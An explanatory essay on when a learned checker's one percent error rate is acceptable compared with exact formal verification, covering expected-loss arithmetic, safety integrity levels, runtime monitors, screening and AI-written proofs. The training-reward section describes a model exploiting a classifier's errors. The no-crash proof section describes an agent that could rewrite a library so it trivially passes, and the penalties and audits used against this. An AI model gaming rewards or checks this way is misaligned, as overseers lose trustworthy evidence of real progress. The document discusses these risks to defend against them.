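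In mathematics, a statement with contradictory assumptions can be proved whatever its conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that had this flaw. It had passed a check that translated it back into ordinary language and compared it with the original. To catch such cases, the project replaces the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the original conclusion.

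These tests find vacuous statements, but they can't detect a statement whose meaning differs slightly from what was intended, an error that seems to be common. Gupta and Joshi report on a system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### Who reads the statement

A long proof makes it easier to overlook the statement being proved, which is usually short. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science with complete proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) found that the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 56 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. A person who trusts the proof checker has to read only the statements.

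That reading is harder than its length suggests, because the statements use 218 definitions of their own instead of those in Lean's shared library, and any of them could differ from the usual meaning. One result, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups and the algebras built from them, has a statement of only 223 lines, but it includes 22 such definitions. Mathematicians were still arguing about the result in public four weeks after publication. Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that a specialist had read the statement and reported what it meant, and the project's records list an AI agent as the reviewer.

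They may overstate what was left to decide in that case. Critics said the constructed groups lack a property the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi themselves report that the formal statement includes that property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the checked proof already answers the objection, and the open question is whether the other definitions are standard too.

Their more general claim is that no program can ever certify that a formal statement matches an informal question. A program can only compare formal objects, so someone would first have to write the question formally, and that version might not match the original. The argument is sound about certainty, but programs can still provide evidence. Testing a specification on examples or checking it for contradictions can find many mismatches. The mismatches these tests miss can be very small. In the formal proof of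 the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, a reader noticed that the written argument let one constant depend on the packing, when the intended claim needed a single constant for all packings.

As formal proofs become easier to produce, reading the statements takes up a larger share of the remaining work. Kallel and El Louadi suggest using library definitions wherever they exist, even if the files get longer, because many people have already checked those definitions. They also want journals to record who compared each formal statement with the question it is meant to answer.

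## When a one percent error rate is acceptable

The best networks that Phan and colleagues trained falsely accepted between 0% and 0.33% of the states in their tests, a range they believed to be "acceptable in many practical applications". Five years later, Cairoli and colleagues, including Phan's co-author Nicola Paoletti, wrote that a learned substitute for a model checker is inherently approximate, so assurances about its performance on new cases are essential, especially in safety-critical domains.

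The two positions are closer than they sound. Phan and colleagues also tested their networks statistically, and their example of a suitable use is monitoring a system's performance, where a small chance of missing a problem does little harm. Cairoli and colleagues also want a learned checker, because they consider exact checking at runtime infeasible for real-world applications. The two groups differ on whether a low average error rate in testing is enough, or whether the system must also flag verdicts that shouldn't be trusted.

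One argument for accepting a 1% average error rate is that exact verification often can't finish in time, so the alternative is a cruder check or none. The exact checker's model of the system may also be wrong more than 1% of the time, and a monitor is usually one of several protections. But the average is measured over a test set, while the controller has to act on one particular state, which may belong to a group where the classifier is often wrong. A system that flags doubtful verdicts can respond to them, for example by switching to a verified controller.

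Flagging looks like the better policy wherever a safe default exists, because a needless flag then does little damage. But flagging doesn't make the checker exact. Conformal guarantees are also averages, and they fail under many of the same changes in the inputs. Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable therefore depends mostly on how much harm the errors do.

### The expected loss per case

A learned checker loses money, or anything else of value, in two ways. It fails good cases and it passes bad ones. Multiplying how often each happens by its cost gives

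expected loss = base rate × false-rejection rate × cost of a false rejection + (1 − base rate) × false-acceptance rate × cost of a false acceptance

Suppose 90% of cases are good, both error rates are 1%, a false rejection costs $10 and a false acceptance costs $1,000. False rejections then contribute 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = $0.09 per case, and false acceptances contribute 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = $1.00. The total is $1.09. The exact checker makes neither kind of error, because its verdicts define them, so replacing it pays only if it costs at least $1.09 more per case than the learned one. (A wrong specification harms both checkers about equally and drops out of the comparison. It still matters to whether either is good enough.)

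Computing time is often the smaller part of that cost. At five cents per core-hour, the 0.9 seconds that dReal spends on a cruise-control state costs about a thousandth of a cent, far below any plausible loss from errors. But a controller that needs an answer within 100 milliseconds can't use dReal at all, so the figure compared with $1.09 has to include the cost of the delay.

The rule also shows when the learned checker is worse than no checker. A user can always pass everything or fail everything, and these policies have expected losses of their own:

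| Base rate | Pass everything | Fail everything | Learned checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $990 | $0.10 | $9.90 |
| 50% | $500 | $5.00 | $5.05 |
| 90% | $100 | $9.00 | $1.09 |
| 99% | $10 | $9.90 | $0.20 |
| 99.99% | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.10 |

With these costs, the checker is worth using only if between about 50.3% and 99.99% of cases are good. Below that range, failing everything is cheaper, even though the checker is right 99% of the time. Above it, bad cases are so rare that the checker's false rejections cost more than the bad cases it catches would have cost.

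An engineer can also apply the rule separately to acceptances and rejections. Out of 1,000 cases at a 90% base rate, the checker accepts 892, one of them bad, so exactly checking an accepted case prevents an average loss of $1,000 ÷ 892, or $1.12. It rejects 108, nine of them good, so exactly checking a rejected case prevents an average loss of $0.83. If the exact check costs less than $0.83, it should run on every case. If it costs between $0.83 and $1.12, it should run only on acceptances. If it costs more than $1.12, it should not run at all.

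Withholding doubtful verdicts changes the answer much more. The conformal monitors of Bortolussi and colleagues withheld 4.7% of verdicts on average and caught 99.5% of the errors. If the checker in the example could do the same, and the exact checker handled the withheld cases, the loss would be 4.7% of the price of an exact check plus about half a cent. This is less than the loss from using either checker alone whenever an exact check costs between roughly 0.6 cents and $23. The $23 limit is probably too high, because those monitors started with about a third as many errors, and a less accurate one would have to withhold more verdicts. Still, there is often no need to choose between a learned checker and an exact one, provided that withheld cases can wait.

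### Where the average misleads

Expected loss is the same for one accident that costs a million dollars as for a million accidents that cost a dollar each. Treating these as equal is reasonable for someone who can continue after a loss. In the example, one case in 1,000 is a false acceptance. If a false acceptance destroys the machine, the machine has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 cases and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. For irreversible harm, it makes more sense to limit the probability that it ever happens than to limit the average loss.

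The operator saves money by skipping the exact check, but a false acceptance may harm a passenger or customer. The people who bear that risk may not accept it, even if the combined expense and harm are low.

Correlated errors can make the worst outcomes far worse without changing the average. Suppose a company processes 10,000 cases in a batch, 1,000 of them bad. At a one percent error rate, it should expect ten false acceptances, which cost $10,000. If errors are independent, only about one batch in 300 will have 20 or more. But the checker might pass every bad case in one batch out of 100, perhaps because a supplier has changed a format, and none in the other 99. The average is still ten, but the bad batch costs a million dollars, which might bankrupt a company that could absorb $10,000 per batch.

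The rule fails more completely when there is an opponent, because the false-acceptance rate then depends on what the opponent submits as well as on the checker. If 1% of bad cases pass, someone who can freely submit different ones will need about 100 attempts on average to find one that passes. If the checker is deterministic, that case will pass every time afterward. Once every bad submission is one known to pass, the loss in the example rises from $1.09 per case to $100.09, slightly worse than having no checker. The useful comparison is then between the cost of the search and the value of a success to the opponent. In software, that cost is falling. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI is making vulnerabilities cheaper both to find and to exploit.

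The engineer has only an estimate of the error rates. Suppose a checker has correctly failed all 30 bad cases in its test. With 95% confidence, its false-acceptance rate is below 9.5%, so the loss could be as high as $9.59 per case. Failing every case would cost $9.00, so the engineer can't conclude from this test that the checker is worth having. Using the upper limit may be too strict for a routine business decision, since expected loss depends on the average of the possible rates and not on the worst plausible one. If every rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the average after this test would be 3.1%, for a loss of $3.22. An engineer who only wants the best decision on average can use that figure, but one who has to demonstrate to a regulator that the checker is good enough needs the upper limit.

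The costs are also uncertain. False acceptances account for 92% of the loss in the example, so doubling the cost of each one nearly doubles the total loss, while doubling the cost of each false rejection adds only nine cents.

### Engineering targets for dangerous failures

Safety engineers rarely use average loss to decide whether an error rate is acceptable. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions that use electronics and software, grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, the target is a probability of failing when needed. For one needed more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

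| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

A demand is a situation in which the function has to act, which for a monitor means a bad state. The middle column is therefore comparable to the false-acceptance rate, not the accuracy. A rate of exactly 1% lies on the border between the two lowest levels, and the standard puts it in SIL 1.

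Some published networks appear to have error rates below one percent. In the balanced tests of Phan and colleagues, the cruise-control and pendulum networks missed none of about 5,000 bad states. By the rule of three, their false-acceptance rates were below about 0.06% with 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 3 range. But the mix of bad states in real demands may differ from the mix in those tests.

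The hourly targets are much harder to meet. If bad situations arise once every 100 hours and the checker misses 1% of them, dangerous failures occur at a rate of 10^−4 per hour, ten times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. With a 1% miss rate and no other protection, a system can meet even SIL 1 only if bad situations arise no more than once every 1,000 hours.

Aviation has far stricter limits. American and European guidance for large aeroplanes puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition at about 10^−9 per flight hour. If a checker that misses 1% of bad situations were the only protection, meeting that limit would require such situations to arise no more than once in ten million flight hours, which is over 1,100 years of continuous flight.

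A good test result wouldn't qualify a learned checker for a safety level under IEC 61508. The standard's numerical targets apply to random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. For design faults, including those in software, the standard prescribes development and review methods. A learned checker's errors resemble design faults because the same input produces the same error every time.

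A learned checker can still be very useful as an extra layer when the alternative is not having that layer at all. If it catches 99% of bad situations and doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the other layers, it cuts the remaining risk a hundredfold.

### A monitor that switches to a safe controller

A runtime monitor usually can't wait for the exact verdict, so the right comparison is with failing everything, which here means running the cautious controller all the time. By the expected-loss rule, the learned monitor is better if

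cost of a missed danger ÷ cost of needless caution < odds that an accepted state is good

If 99% of states are good and the monitor misclassifies 1% of good states and 1% of bad ones, the odds that a state it accepts is good are 99 × 99, or about 9,800 to 1. The monitor is therefore worth using if a missed danger does less than about 9,800 times as much harm as a needless period of cautious control.

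The cruise controller almost certainly meets this condition, because "unsafe" in that benchmark means driving 1 m/s too slowly. Monitoring it is close to the performance monitoring that Phan and colleagues had in mind. The artificial pancreas that Bortolussi and colleagues also tested may not meet the condition. A missed danger could kill the patient, while a few minutes of cautious dosing may do very little harm, so the ratio could easily be far above 9,800. The two networks were about equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy gives an engineer almost no help in deciding which to deploy.

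A monitor that looks ten seconds ahead can catch a danger on a later check if it misses it at first, although it tends to make the same errors on neighbouring states. Some systems don't get a later check. Wan and colleagues point out that a robot's checker often has to return a verdict before the task is finished, because a single wrong action can damage the hardware. For such systems, a 1% false-acceptance rate is tolerable only if something else, such as a mechanical limit on force, prevents the worst outcomes.

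### Screening candidates before an experiment

Of the common uses, screening is where a one percent error rate is most acceptable, because a later experiment catches every false acceptance, and each one wastes a single experiment.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 candidates are good, each experiment costs $1,000, and each success is worth $20,000. Testing every candidate would cost $100 million and find successes worth $20 million. A learned checker with false-acceptance and false-rejection rates of 1% would accept 1,980 candidates, half of them good. Testing only those would cost about $2 million and find successes worth $19.8 million, which makes the search profitable. The profit would still be about $8.9 million if the false-acceptance rate were 10%, so a 1% rate is much lower than it needs to be.

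False rejections need more attention, since nobody tests the candidates that the checker rejects. At a 1% rate, only ten good candidates are lost. But if the real rate is much higher than the rate measured in testing, perhaps because the new candidates are unlike the training data, an audit of the rejects may not reveal it. Suppose the laboratory tests 299 random rejects and finds no good ones. This shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of the rejects are good. But 1% of about 98,000 rejects is about 980 good candidates, nearly as many as the checker found. The audit is more likely to reveal the loss if it focuses on rejects that are close to the cutoff or unlike the training data.

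### A reward for training

The expected-loss rule works badly for training rewards because it assumes fixed error rates and a fixed base rate, and training changes both. One wrongly rewarded answer does almost no harm unless the model learns to produce more like it.

A checker's errors do limited damage if someone notices in time that the model is exploiting them. The developer can then discard the model and return to an earlier version, losing only computing time. A 1% error rate is therefore acceptable as long as an exact check outside the training loop determines whether the model has really improved. The developer can also audit rewarded answers during training. If 5% of them are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer, so frequent small audits can reveal growing exploitation before most rewarded answers are wrong.

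If no exact check exists, even for a sample, the developer can't tell whether the model is getting better at the task or at exploiting the classifier's errors, because the rewards rise in both cases. A 1% error rate measured before training then provides very little reassurance.

### Final acceptance of a proof or program

A 1% false-acceptance rate is least acceptable for proofs and security-critical programs, because other work may depend on the accepted result and an attacker may be looking for the flaw. An exact check of a finished formal proof also usually takes little work compared with finding the proof.

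Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Suppose a learned checker had judged the proofs of all those intermediate theorems, and 1% of the proofs had been wrong. With a 1% false-acceptance rate, it would have accepted about three of the 295 wrong proofs, and even one could be enough to leave the final theorem unproved. The chance of its accepting none would have been about 5%.

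A learned checker can still be useful earlier in the process, where it can discard hopeless drafts, choose which approach to try next or rank candidate lemmas. As long as an exact proof checker makes the final decision, a false acceptance only leads to an extra run of that checker.

A user may also reasonably accept a learned checker's assessment of whether a program's code is readable or its interface sensible, because no exact checker exists for these properties. The case against a 1% error rate applies to properties that an exact checker could verify.

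### When exact checking gets cheaper

The line between these uses moves as exact checking takes less work. The standard example of how much work it used to take is seL4, the core of an operating system, which according to Lim and colleagues took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

Unlike a check on each case, a proof about a whole program is a one-time expense that covers every case within its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of. A proof that takes twenty person-years, at $200,000 per person-year, costs $4 million. Compared with a learned checker that loses $1.09 per case, it would pay for itself after about 3.7 million cases. If AI agents made the proof a hundred times cheaper, it would pay for itself after about 37,000 cases.

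Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest step in this direction so far. With the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Lim and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Take a fuzz harness that the library's developers already maintain. This is a short program that feeds random inputs to the library to see whether it crashes.
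2. Compile the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor, with added instructions that turn memory errors and undefined behaviour into crashes.
3. Generate the statement to prove automatically. In essence, it is that this program never crashes, whatever the input.
4. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, whose small core program checks it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, have it patch the library, then generate the new statement and prove that.

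Anthropic's no-crash proof project covered 239 fuzz-test harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to reach. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but nobody has to read it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

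Even here, the exact checker needed protection from the agent it was checking, because an agent allowed to edit the library could rewrite it so that it trivially can't crash. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

According to EconoTimes, the proofs cover only inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, and they don't establish that the libraries have no other bugs. For some targets, Anthropic is also publishing statements it could not prove. Where Claude patched a library, the proof applies to the patched version, so it doesn't protect users still running the old one.

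Lim and colleagues consider the choice of harness the most serious limit, and illustrate it with a small invented library that opens, reads and closes a data stream. The read function should never return more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly compares the request with the stream's total length. The harness reads only once, when the number of bytes remaining equals the total length, so the proof succeeds for every input. Although the proof is correct, the library is unsafe, because a normal program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will run 16 bytes past the end.

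The proof's limited scope poses a different kind of risk from a 1% error rate. The proof rules out errors in the cases it covers, but it doesn't cover programs that use the library in other ways, and users can't tell from the word "verified" whether their own use is covered. A learned checker tested on a broad sample of real uses might in principle catch a bug that falls outside such a proof.

Their remedy is a harness that turns its input into any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof covers every program that uses the library properly. An agent works out the rules for legal use from the code and documentation, relying in part on a language model to judge whether the rules are right. This puts a learned checker back into the process at an earlier stage, where its mistakes would affect what the theorem means. Lim and colleagues checked the harnesses by hand. They have released harnesses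 for 29 libraries as open challenges, because proofs about arbitrarily long sequences of calls are harder than those Claude wrote.

The proofs are also limited to RISC-V, while most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. But a week after Anthropic's post, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the first that its makers know of. The project used frontier models guided by human experts.

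Users of these proofs still have to trust the model of the processor and operating system, the proof checker and the software underneath it, which carries a small risk. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. Exact checkers therefore also have a nonzero error rate, although fixing shared code like this benefits every program that depends on it.

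As proofs become easier to produce, they should replace learned checkers first where the property is easy to state and the task is entirely digital, as with memory safety or a formal theorem. They will help less in materials screening, where the slow step is a physical calculation or an experiment. In robotics, according to Wan and colleagues, rule-based and formal checks are already easy to run once the system knows the state of the world. Their guarantees hold only if the sensors, physical assumptions and stated criteria represent the task accurately, and easier proofs would not make these more accurate.
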